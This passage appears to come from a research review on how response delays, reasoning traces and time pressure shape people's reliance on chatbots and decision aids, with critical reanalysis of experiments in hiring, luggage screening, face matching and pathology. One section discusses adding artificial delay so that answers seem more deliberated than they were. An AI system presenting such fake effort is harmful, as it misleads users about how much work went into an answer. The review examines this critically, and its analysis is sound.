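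| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 or 20 seconds to the first token | Waited | Higher ratings of thoughtfulness; no detectable change in trust |
| Chen and colleagues, stored answers | Typically 0.3 or 4.3 seconds | Saw the text appear at once or gradually | More votes |
| Chen and colleagues, busy servers | Ordinary or longer than usual | Waited while the text appeared | No detectable change in votes; fewer follow-up questions |
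| Colombatto and Fleming, first experiment | Mostly under 3 seconds | Watched a choice | The choice seemed less confident |
| Maslych and colleagues | 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds | Waited during a conversation | The character seemed less competent |

Task difficulty explains some of the disagreement. Most people thought forecasting was easy for an algorithm, so a long pause may have looked like a malfunction. Helping someone answer a friend's letter seems less routine, and in that experiment a pause made the chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful. This comparison is indirect, however, because the experiments also differed in many other ways. Tan and colleagues compared creative and advisory tasks but did not vary how hard they were.

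The French votes also leave open whether instant answers look careless only on hard questions. If they do, visitors should not have minded instant answers to easy questions. But appearing at once lowered the chance of winning by an estimated 19 percentage points even for answers under 300 characters, which often go with simple questions. The estimate for answers over 1,500 characters was 48 points. The larger penalty for long answers fits the difficulty account, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the penalty grows with length, and long answers do not always go with hard questions.

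Expectations also matter. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, a choice seemed more confident if the previous few had been slow, so people were judging speed partly by comparison. In conversation, people usually reply within a second, so 6.5 seconds of silence from a receptionist seems very long, but nine seconds may seem normal for a chatbot that is about to write several paragraphs. The StatCast studies also predate chatbots' slower "thinking" modes. Someone who has received better answers from these modes has a reason to associate waiting with quality that participants in 2020 did not have.

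Reading about a delay also differs from living through one. People who read a phrase such as "after a long pause" learn that the delay was noteworthy, whereas a third of the people who waited 9 seconds for GPT-4o reported no delay. A real wait takes up people's time and may annoy them, but they can also use it to think. Most of the StatCast studies also showed each person both fast and slow forecasts, while each chatbot user had only one delay. This difference may be part of the explanation but not all of it, because in Study 5 people who read only about slow forecasts still rated them lower than others rated fast ones.

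Finally, the experiments measured separate judgments of confidence, thoughtfulness, accuracy and trust, and the same answer can rate well on one and badly on another. A colleague who replies at once may seem both sure of the answer and careless about it. Efendić and colleagues point out that if people had mainly taken slowness as a sign of doubt, they would have rated the colleague's fast forecasts as more accurate, but they gave the slow ones the higher ratings. A study of one judgment can't contradict a study of another unless people treat the two as the same.

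### Ratings of quality do not show over-reliance

A rating of thoughtfulness, like a trust score, does not show whether people followed the right answers. Suppose a pause raises a chatbot's thoughtfulness ratings by a third of a point. The pause has helped people if they now follow 90% of its right answers, up from 80%, and still follow 40% of its wrong ones. But ratings could rise by the same amount when the pause hurts people, for example if they still follow 80% of the right answers but now follow 60% of the wrong ones.

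The football study came closer, because people chose forecasts and earned money when those forecasts were right. But the 63.5% figure combines correct and incorrect forecasts. Because the response times were random, preferring fast forecasts would not, on average, have made people do worse than picking at random. It would have cost them money only when it led them to pass over a forecast they had better reasons to choose.

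The votes on compar:IA have a similar limitation. Visitors who called a text incorrect because it appeared at once were too suspicious if the text was accurate. If it contained an error, their suspicion was useful, and visitors who preferred the gradual version may have been too trusting. Chen and colleagues propose showing people answers of known accuracy and asking them how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be right. To measure over-reliance, researchers would also have to record what people did with each answer at each speed, and whether they could have caught the errors themselves.

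## What users see while they wait, and artificial delay

In the chatbot experiment with waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds, participants saw only a pulsing cursor until the first word arrived. Tan and colleagues left out "thinking" labels to study the wait by itself. Reasoning models in everyday use usually fill the wait with text, which may be a status line such as "Analyzing your request", a summary of the model's reasoning, or the reasoning trace (the full text the model writes before its answer). Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that DeepSeek R1 provides the trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. Someone who trusts a slow answer may therefore be reacting to the wait, the text, or both.

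In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described personal problems, such as a bad habit, to a chatbot that replied with a suggestion. Before the suggestion appeared, two of the three groups saw a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds, which stressed expertise for one group and emotional support for the other. Ratings of understanding and trust averaged 71.6 out of 100 in the expertise group and 61.7 in the group that saw no thinking. But the group that saw no thinking also seems to have waited less, so the text, the wait or both could explain the difference.

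Both versions of the pane lasted the same amount of time, so comparing them isolates the effect of the wording. The supportive version made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive (49.1 compared with 39.2), but the two did not differ significantly on understanding and trust.

Neither version affected the advice, because a separate prompt produced the "thinking" and the advice came from the same prompt in all three groups. The researchers had tried GPT-5 but found it too slow for a flowing conversation, so they used GPT-4o and showed the pane for five seconds before each answer. One participant nevertheless took the pane as confirmation that the chatbot's information came from reliable sources. Others felt let down when the pane seemed promising but a basic suggestion followed.

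### When reasoning persuades

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, controlled the wait more carefully. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and judge 40 applicants. For the first 20, participants and the AI saw the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a personality-fit score. The researchers told them the AI lacked this score, which counted more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

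One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another read brief reasoning with one argument for the recommendation, and the last read extensive reasoning with three. The text appeared at 20 words a second, and the spinner ran for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear.

| | Spinner only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
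| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants knew more than the AI, brief reasoning raised agreement by four points. The waits matched, so the text must have caused the rise. Extensive reasoning did no better, though it took longer to appear (about nine seconds instead of three in the paper's example).

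Higher agreement would be a sign of better calibrated trust if the reasoning had helped people recognise when the AI was right, but the reasoning covered only education and experience, not the score that the AI lacked. Showing it also did not make the AI more accurate. Each decision was a yes or no, so whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, exactly one was right. The researchers designed the task so that people with all three scores would be more accurate than the AI. Anyone more accurate than the AI must be right in more than half of their disagreements with it, so deferring to it more often will usually lose them more right answers than it gains.

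The smaller gains in accuracy are weaker evidence of harm than they look. Reasoning had slightly raised accuracy on the first 20 applicants, when the AI was the better judge, so those groups started from a higher level and could gain less without making worse final decisions. The agreement figures also combine right and wrong recommendations, so they do not show how well people told right advice from wrong.

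The reasoning in this experiment was also unusually one-sided. The researchers had a model condense Gemini 2.5 Pro's original reasoning, and for the extensive version they asked it for three reasons supporting the decision. A real trace often includes doubts and false starts, which might make readers more cautious.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues compared real traces with other kinds of explanation and measured responses to right and wrong answers separately. They showed high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, earning 25 cents for each accurate judgment. Half the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

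| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same number of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with no explanation, the highest of any condition.

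None of these rankings is reliable, because each group made only about 200 judgments. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference in discrimination between two groups is nearly 20 points, larger than any difference in the table.

If the figures are roughly right, the best display depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Showing the trace instead of arguments for and against led people to accept about 7 more of every 100 right answers and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the trace is the worse choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. If the AI is right 90% of the time and people follow it at the same rates, the harm would have to be about nine times the benefit for the trace to be the worse choice.

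Participants were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. They said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards to justify the answer.

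Some participants said they might solve a problem if they had more time, which puts them in much the same position as a capable person in a hurry. On these problems, they judged 47.4% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.8% with a summary, 61.7% with the full trace and 64.0% with arguments for and against. These subgroups are even smaller, so the figures are only suggestive. But of the three explanations, the summary, which most commercial products show, seems to have helped these participants least.

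Full traces are hard to use when time is short. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that readers found DeepSeek R1's traces more mentally demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards. A doctor with only a minute may take a long trace as a sign of careful work and never reach the step that went wrong.

In the hiring experiment, managers had an important fact that the AI lacked, and reading its reasoning made them give that fact less weight. Most participants in the exam experiment had little to rely on besides the explanation, so almost any text could help them. A reasoning display is therefore most likely to do harm when the user has relevant information that the model lacks, as a nurse who has just examined the patient often does.

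### Fillers and loading icons

A system that speaks can fill a pause without revealing any reasoning. Maslych and colleagues tested this with their virtual-reality characters. Some characters filled the wait by touching their chin or turning their head and saying something like "Hmm, one moment". Others had a rotating icon above their heads and made a processing sound, and the rest stood silent.

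With waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds, the gestures and speech made the characters seem quicker to respond than silence did. They did not significantly improve ratings of competence or engagement at any delay. The icon and sound had no significant effect on any rating, and two participants at first mistook the icon for an error. Still, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the gestures and speech first for future systems, and only 7 preferred a wait with no cues.

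These fillers made waiting more pleasant without making the characters seem more competent. The researchers worry that human-like cues could still discourage people from checking what they hear, and they suggest neutral signals where critical judgment matters, as in medicine. Their experiment did not test this concern, because it did not measure whether participants caught mistakes.

The longer waits in this experiment were artificial, because the researchers held back replies that were ready after about 1.5 seconds. When a character said "one moment" four seconds later, it was only waiting for a timer, yet one participant said that the gesture "made me subconsciously realize they were thinking".

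### Should designers add delay?

Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some answers. Their reasons include the higher thoughtfulness ratings after longer waits and the idea of positive friction, a small obstacle that interrupts automatic behaviour and encourages people to think. A learning tool could use a pause to ask students what they expect the answer to include. The suggestion has some support from Park, who found that a slow algorithm helped people tell good algorithms from bad ones.

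The objection is that a delay unrelated to computation misleads people about how much work went into an answer. Felicia Tan, the study's lead author, told WSN, New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Her paper borrows the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation or slow pacing that simulates mental effort. It warns that novices may be more easily misled than experts, and users cannot check how long the computation took.

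*Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) similarly criticizes chatbots' typing animations, arguing that the answer is complete before the animation begins. That is wrong about ordinary streaming, in which words appear as the model generates them, but the developers of the French site compar:IA did intend to animate stored answers this way. According to Chen and colleagues, who studied the site, its software split each stored answer into about fifteen pieces and added short pauses to imitate live generation. A flaw cut the pauses short, which is why stored answers appeared almost at once and lost so many votes.

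Tan and colleagues' own data give little support to the claim that people use a pause to reflect. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, only 5 (about 4%) described using it productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited 9 seconds, and they made up about a tenth of those who noticed a wait of that length. None of the roughly 66 people who noticed a 20-second wait described doing the same. If people simply needed more time to think, the longer wait should have produced more reflection.

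The 4% is probably an undercount, because the survey asked how the delay had affected people's use of the assistant and their opinion of its answers, not what they did while they waited. Another 12 people said they had changed how they worked, for instance by putting more into each prompt, asking fewer questions or double-checking the output. Even the productive uses of the wait had little to do with over-reliance, since nobody can check an answer that has not arrived. People can form their own view while they wait, as Park's participants did in a simple visual task, but someone who has asked a chatbot for a slogan may have no estimate to compare with its answer.

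An AI's reasoning may sway people even when they have already formed their own view. Chen, Gao and Liang had every participant decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and reading its reasoning still drew people towards the AI.

An unexplained delay also gives someone in a hurry less time to use the answer. If a dispatcher has 30 seconds to act on an answer, a 9-second artificial delay leaves 21 seconds to read and check it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that even small artificial waits could be risky in settings such as healthcare.

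A wait also seems unnecessary for giving an impression of effort once people can see work in progress. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Buell and Norton (2011) with simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued a service more when they watched a display of the search than when identical results appeared at once. But with the same display, they tended to value the service less as the wait increased from 10 seconds towards 60. Chen and colleagues likewise detected no benefit from slower streaming, and conclude that their results do not support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful.

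Slowing a stored answer to a readable pace is easier to defend, because it might help people follow the text. To test this, Chen and colleagues propose telling half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the slower version loses its advantage among those readers, the advantage came from a false belief about effort. If it keeps its advantage, the slower text is probably just easier to follow.

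The same test could settle much of the ethical argument. A pause for students to predict the answer can work even if they know it is deliberate, so the designer has no reason to hide it. But if a pause raises a model's ratings only while users believe the model is thinking, it depends on deceiving them. Tan and colleagues recommend explaining deliberate pacing to users or letting them control it, which would preserve any real benefit and remove most of the deception.

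## Experiments with decision aids when the person has little time

Some experiments shorten the time a person has to decide, instead of adding a deliberate pause before the machine responds. Most of them use simple decision aids, which recommend a choice such as "threat" or "no threat" and leave the final decision to the person.

Hurried people usually make more mistakes, but that doesn't show that they relied too much on a machine. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions on their own and then again with a system for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of right answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10.3 points under high pressure. The system searched for literature and didn't recommend answers, so the smaller gain probably reflects less time to search and read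 rather than too much trust.

It therefore helps to ask separately whether hurried people follow an aid more often, whether they are worse at telling right advice from wrong, and whether their final decisions are less accurate. Suppose time pressure raises someone's follow rate from 80% to 90% on right advice and from 40% to 50% on wrong advice. The gap between the two rates, which measures discrimination, stays at 40 points. If each decision is a yes or no and the aid is right 90% of the time, the person's accuracy rises from 78% to 86%.

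### Screening luggage

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the image in the first experiment, and after they inspected it but before they made a final decision in the second.

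The shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but hurt only the people who worked alone when the advice came afterwards. Perhaps people who have already looked at a bag know how sure they are, and can use the advice on the bags they could not make out. But each order was tested in a separate experiment, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed. In both, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

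Neither experiment found that time pressure improved performance, although earlier work had. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and did as well as it or better. The 2013 follow-up found that time pressure helped less when the target was easy to find. That makes sense, because someone who can easily spot a target has less to gain from advice.

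Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that hurried people depended more on an aid. They gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half the bags, participants first saw advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Averaged over bags with and without advice, accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and the aid did not significantly change this gap.

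The researchers give two reasons why their result differs from the earlier ones. First, the earlier experiments set much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. Second, participants had no good reason to rely on this aid more, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. The second reason is less convincing for the hurried group, whose accuracy of 83.7% was slightly below the aid's 85%.

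Hurried participants missed more threats (by 9.4 percentage points) and raised more false alarms (by 4.0 points). Some of the extra misses may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a response as "no threat" if time ran out before the participant answered, even if the participant had been suspicious of the bag.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later experiment by Rieger and Manzey, recorded how thoroughly people checked. Participants uncovered a simulated medical image bit by bit with a mouse to look for target letters. Time pressure made them worse at the task when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they often accepted its advice without a thorough check. They still did worse than the aid alone, so people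 can evidently overrule an aid too often when it is right, even if they check too little to catch its errors.

### Matching faces

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* separates people's own judgments from their response to advice. The 129 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants gave a first answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The first row of the table is derived from the averages in the paper.

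| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 67.6% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Final answer right | 79.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Changed their answer | 14.8% | 17.0% | 17.7% |

Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered the accuracy of first answers by about 5 points and the accuracy of final answers by only about 2. Participants also changed their answers more often, which the researchers interpret as greater reliance on the system. But their first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed with the system more often and could have switched more without being any more willing to accept its answer when they disagreed.

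The system made two errors at each time limit. When it was wrong, seeing its verdict cut participants' accuracy by 31% of its original level after 10 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 seconds and 44% after 2. With so few errors, these differences could be due to chance. Hurried participants ended up agreeing with more of the system's errors, so their discrimination fell. This was partly because they had more often made the same mistake before they saw the verdict.

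Participants lost far more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. By a rough calculation, they kept their first answer about half the time when it conflicted with a correct verdict. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 92.3% of the time. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had described their first answer as a guess, compared with 6.7% where they had said "definitely".

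The researchers had first run the experiment with an easier set of faces. The pattern was the same but the effects were not statistically significant, perhaps because participants did so well alone that the system could do little to help.

### Explanations when time is short

Showing hurried people the reasons for an aid's advice might help them judge it. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uninhabited vehicle (a drone or similar craft for land or sea) to send on a mission.

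*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a later experiment with this kind of task. The participant compares two vehicles on how soon they would arrive, how easily others could discover them and how much fuel they would use. Each factor has a weight, such as 80% for arrival time, and conditions such as rain can change the vehicles' figures. A low-transparency display shows how the aid assessed the importance of each factor. A high-transparency display also shows which conditions the aid took into account and their predicted effect on each vehicle.

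With 12 seconds, Tatasciore and Loft's participants were less accurate at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and they found the work more demanding. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a fall in the rate at which people detected the aid's errors.

Greater transparency made participants more accurate on average and raised their trust in the aid, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit. Transparency can still be worth having when time is short.

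According to the later paper, transparency in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. This is a serious limitation if the person's main job is to catch the aid's mistakes. Reading time alone may not explain the difference, because in the later experiment, which allowed up to 25 seconds, people decided faster with the more transparent display. More likely, a glance at the reasons is enough to make good advice look sound, whereas finding an error means comparing those reasons with the map and the figures.

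Letting people decide how much explanation they want does not seem to help either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that operators who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting. The best kind of help may depend on the time available, as *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found with logic puzzles.

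### Deciding whether to attack

Salatino and colleagues expected that time pressure would make people rely more on an AI's advice and so change their decisions. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In half of the conditions, an AI made a recommendation after the participants had reviewed the scenario. Some scenarios had a clear answer. In others, attacking would eliminate enemies but could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk.

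The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the dilemmas. Only the type of scenario had a significant effect on how often they attacked. Neither the time limit nor the AI did, so the decisions do not support the hypothesis.

However, the number of attacks is a crude measure of reliance. If an AI recommends attacking in half of the dilemmas and holding back in the rest, people could follow it much more often under time pressure and still attack just as often overall. Over-reliance is also hard to measure in a dilemma, because people may reasonably disagree about whether the advice is wrong.

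People felt less responsible for their decisions when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. The ratings averaged 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues consider the effect of the time limit consistent with over-reliance, but the averages for each limit include decisions made without AI. People may feel less responsible for any choice they had only four seconds to make.

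### Pathologists and tumour cells

Trained professionals might resist bad advice better than students or online volunteers do. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology staff (25 pathologists, two residents and one other). More than half had over 15 years of experience.

The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 35% when the true figure is 15%, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

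The experts estimated 20 images on their own. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model, very accurate on about half of the images but often far off on the others.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of the same experiment, with the same 28 people and 560 estimates made with AI, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The table gives the main results, with errors in percentage points and reliance as reported in the 2026 paper.

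| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. When they had its help, the countdown raised their average error by only half a point, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI may have reduced some of the harm of hurrying, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

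To count cases of automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% line. In 67 of the 560 cases, an expert started on the opposite side from the AI and then moved to the AI's side. In 29 of these the AI corrected a mistake, and in 38 the expert switched from a right judgment to a wrong one. Both papers report those 38 cases as 7%, which is their share of all estimates made with AI, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate at which experts followed wrong advice must be higher, because it counts only the cases where the AI was wrong.

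This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but with so few cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The equal counts also don't show whether discrimination changed, because that also depends on how the 29 corrections were split between the two conditions.

When wrong advice overturned a right judgment, the final estimate missed the truth by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the errors varied so much within each group of 19 that a gap of 8 points could easily arise by chance.

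The rise in reliance has stronger statistical support (p = 0.017). The researchers calculated reliance as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

When the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the AI's, this measure of reliance equals the weight of advice. But the formula ignores the direction of the change. If an expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and the expert's final estimate is 30%, the expert has moved away from the AI's estimate, yet reliance is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. The weight of advice would be −0.5.

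The two-week gap between estimates is also a problem because people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice. If an expert says 40% in the first round, the AI says 60%, and the expert ignores it but says 45% in the second round, the formula still gives a reliance of 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so the countdown could have raised the reliance score without increasing the AI's influence. The count of overturned judgments has the same weakness, since an expert who says 24% in the first round and 27% two weeks later has crossed the 25% line without any help. Having some experts estimate the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the effect came from ordinary inconsistency.

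The 2026 paper also uses a regression to estimate how much weight the final estimates gave to the AI and to the expert's own first estimate. With the countdown, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis accounts for direction but not for inconsistency. The AI's figure would help predict an expert's final estimate even if the expert never looked at it, because both depend on how many tumour cells the image contains. If hurried first estimates are less consistent, they predict the final ones less well, and the regression assigns more weight to the AI.

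Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when they worked alone. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this could protect these experts from bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice. They also acknowledge that a countdown is an artificial form of time pressure, since pathologists usually hurry because many samples are waiting.

An AI can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) deals with false confirmation, in which an AI's error reinforces an expert's own wrong opinion. The 7% figure excludes such cases because it counts only judgments that were right at first.

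### Before the advice or after it

In the drift diffusion model, advice that gives people a head start towards one answer should sway them more when they are hurried. *Under Pressure* (Van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, reports a small test of this. In it, 74 people judged patterns that resembled QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human expert that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice acted mainly by shifting people's starting point, and the shift towards agreement was generally stronger under time pressure. This result supports the head-start account, whereas the aircraft experiment by Strickland and colleagues did not.

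When people had enough time, they were biased against the AI that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this bias, which should have helped because the AI's advice was still slightly better than a coin toss, but it did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only for the more accurate advice.

Which part of the decision gets shortened may also matter. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to look at a problem and how long they had to make the final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, while the effect of having longer to look at the problem depended on the task. They tended to stick to their first answers.

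Limiting how long people can look and limiting how long they have to decide can have opposite effects, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the idea that hurried people rely on machines. In the face-matching experiment, participants had less time to look but as long as they liked to respond to the system's verdict. The short look weakened their own judgments, so they had more to gain from advice. Someone who has already formed an opinion and then gets only a moment to consider the AI's answer may not have time to change their mind, and so could reject good advice as well as bad.

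## Experiments with chatbots and coding assistants when the person has little time

A luggage screener's decision aid gives advice unprompted, but someone using a chatbot has to decide whether to ask, type the question, wait for the reply and read it, all of which takes time they could have spent thinking. A chatbot can also do much more of the task. People in a hurry might therefore consult it less often, or hand over more work when they do.

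### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known original puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

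Study 1 had no time limit and serves as a baseline. Of its 359 participants, 238 had the chatbot, and they consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. They were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65.

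In Study 2, 485 people worked alone on one randomly chosen puzzle and could use the chatbot on the other six. Of these people, 228 had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. The follow rates in the table cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
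| Followed wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Discrimination | +5.7 points | −4.9 points |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but hurried participants consulted it slightly less and followed less of its advice. The drop in following advice was mostly for correct advice, so their discrimination became negative. The change in discrimination was not statistically significant (p = 0.102), so the experiment does not establish that time pressure made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

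Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, but their main text does not explain how timeouts affected the follow rates, which adds to the uncertainty. For example, people might intend to follow 80% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice, but run out of time on a tenth of the puzzles. If each timeout counts as not following the advice, the follow rates become 72% and 67.5%, and discrimination barely changes, from 5 points to 4.5. But if a timeout counts as a wrong answer, and every wrong answer counts as following wrong advice, the rates become 72% and 77.5%. Discrimination then falls to −5.5 points, although people judged the advice the same way in both cases.

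People's own answers could also have affected the follow rates. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, so someone who ignored its advice would still often match it when it was wrong. Without the chatbot, accuracy on the puzzle was 46.9% with no time limit and 32.6% with 30 seconds, so hurried people would have matched right advice less often even if they had ignored it. Because participants gave no answer before consulting the chatbot, the follow rates don't measure how often its advice led them to abandon a correct one.

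Shaw and Nave did find an effect of time pressure when they combined this experiment with Study 1 and a third study, on incentives and feedback. They looked at cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They called giving the chatbot's answer "cognitive surrender", overriding it and getting the puzzle right "cognitive offloading", and overriding it but still getting the puzzle wrong a "failed override". Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading (p = 0.044), although the 95% confidence interval ran from almost no effect to a tenfold increase.

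That ratio makes the rise in surrender look larger than it was. Under time pressure, the share of offloading fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, while failed overrides rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Surrender therefore rose by only about 4 points. Many of the extra failed overrides may have come from people who doubted the chatbot but could not solve the puzzle in 30 seconds. If so, time pressure mainly made it harder to replace a wrong answer, rather than making people more willing to accept one.

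### A higher score or a smaller loss

Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate chatbot "buffered" the harm from time pressure. This could mean that hurried people scored higher with an accurate chatbot than without one, or that time pressure lowered scores less when people had an accurate chatbot. The table shows accuracy in Study 2, where frequent users are people who consulted the chatbot on at least two puzzles.

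| | No limit | 30 seconds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | 14.3 points |
| People who used it once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% | 17.5 points |
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% | 8.7 points |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% | 8.3 points |

Frequent users under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles with an accurate chatbot, far more than people solved alone with unlimited time.

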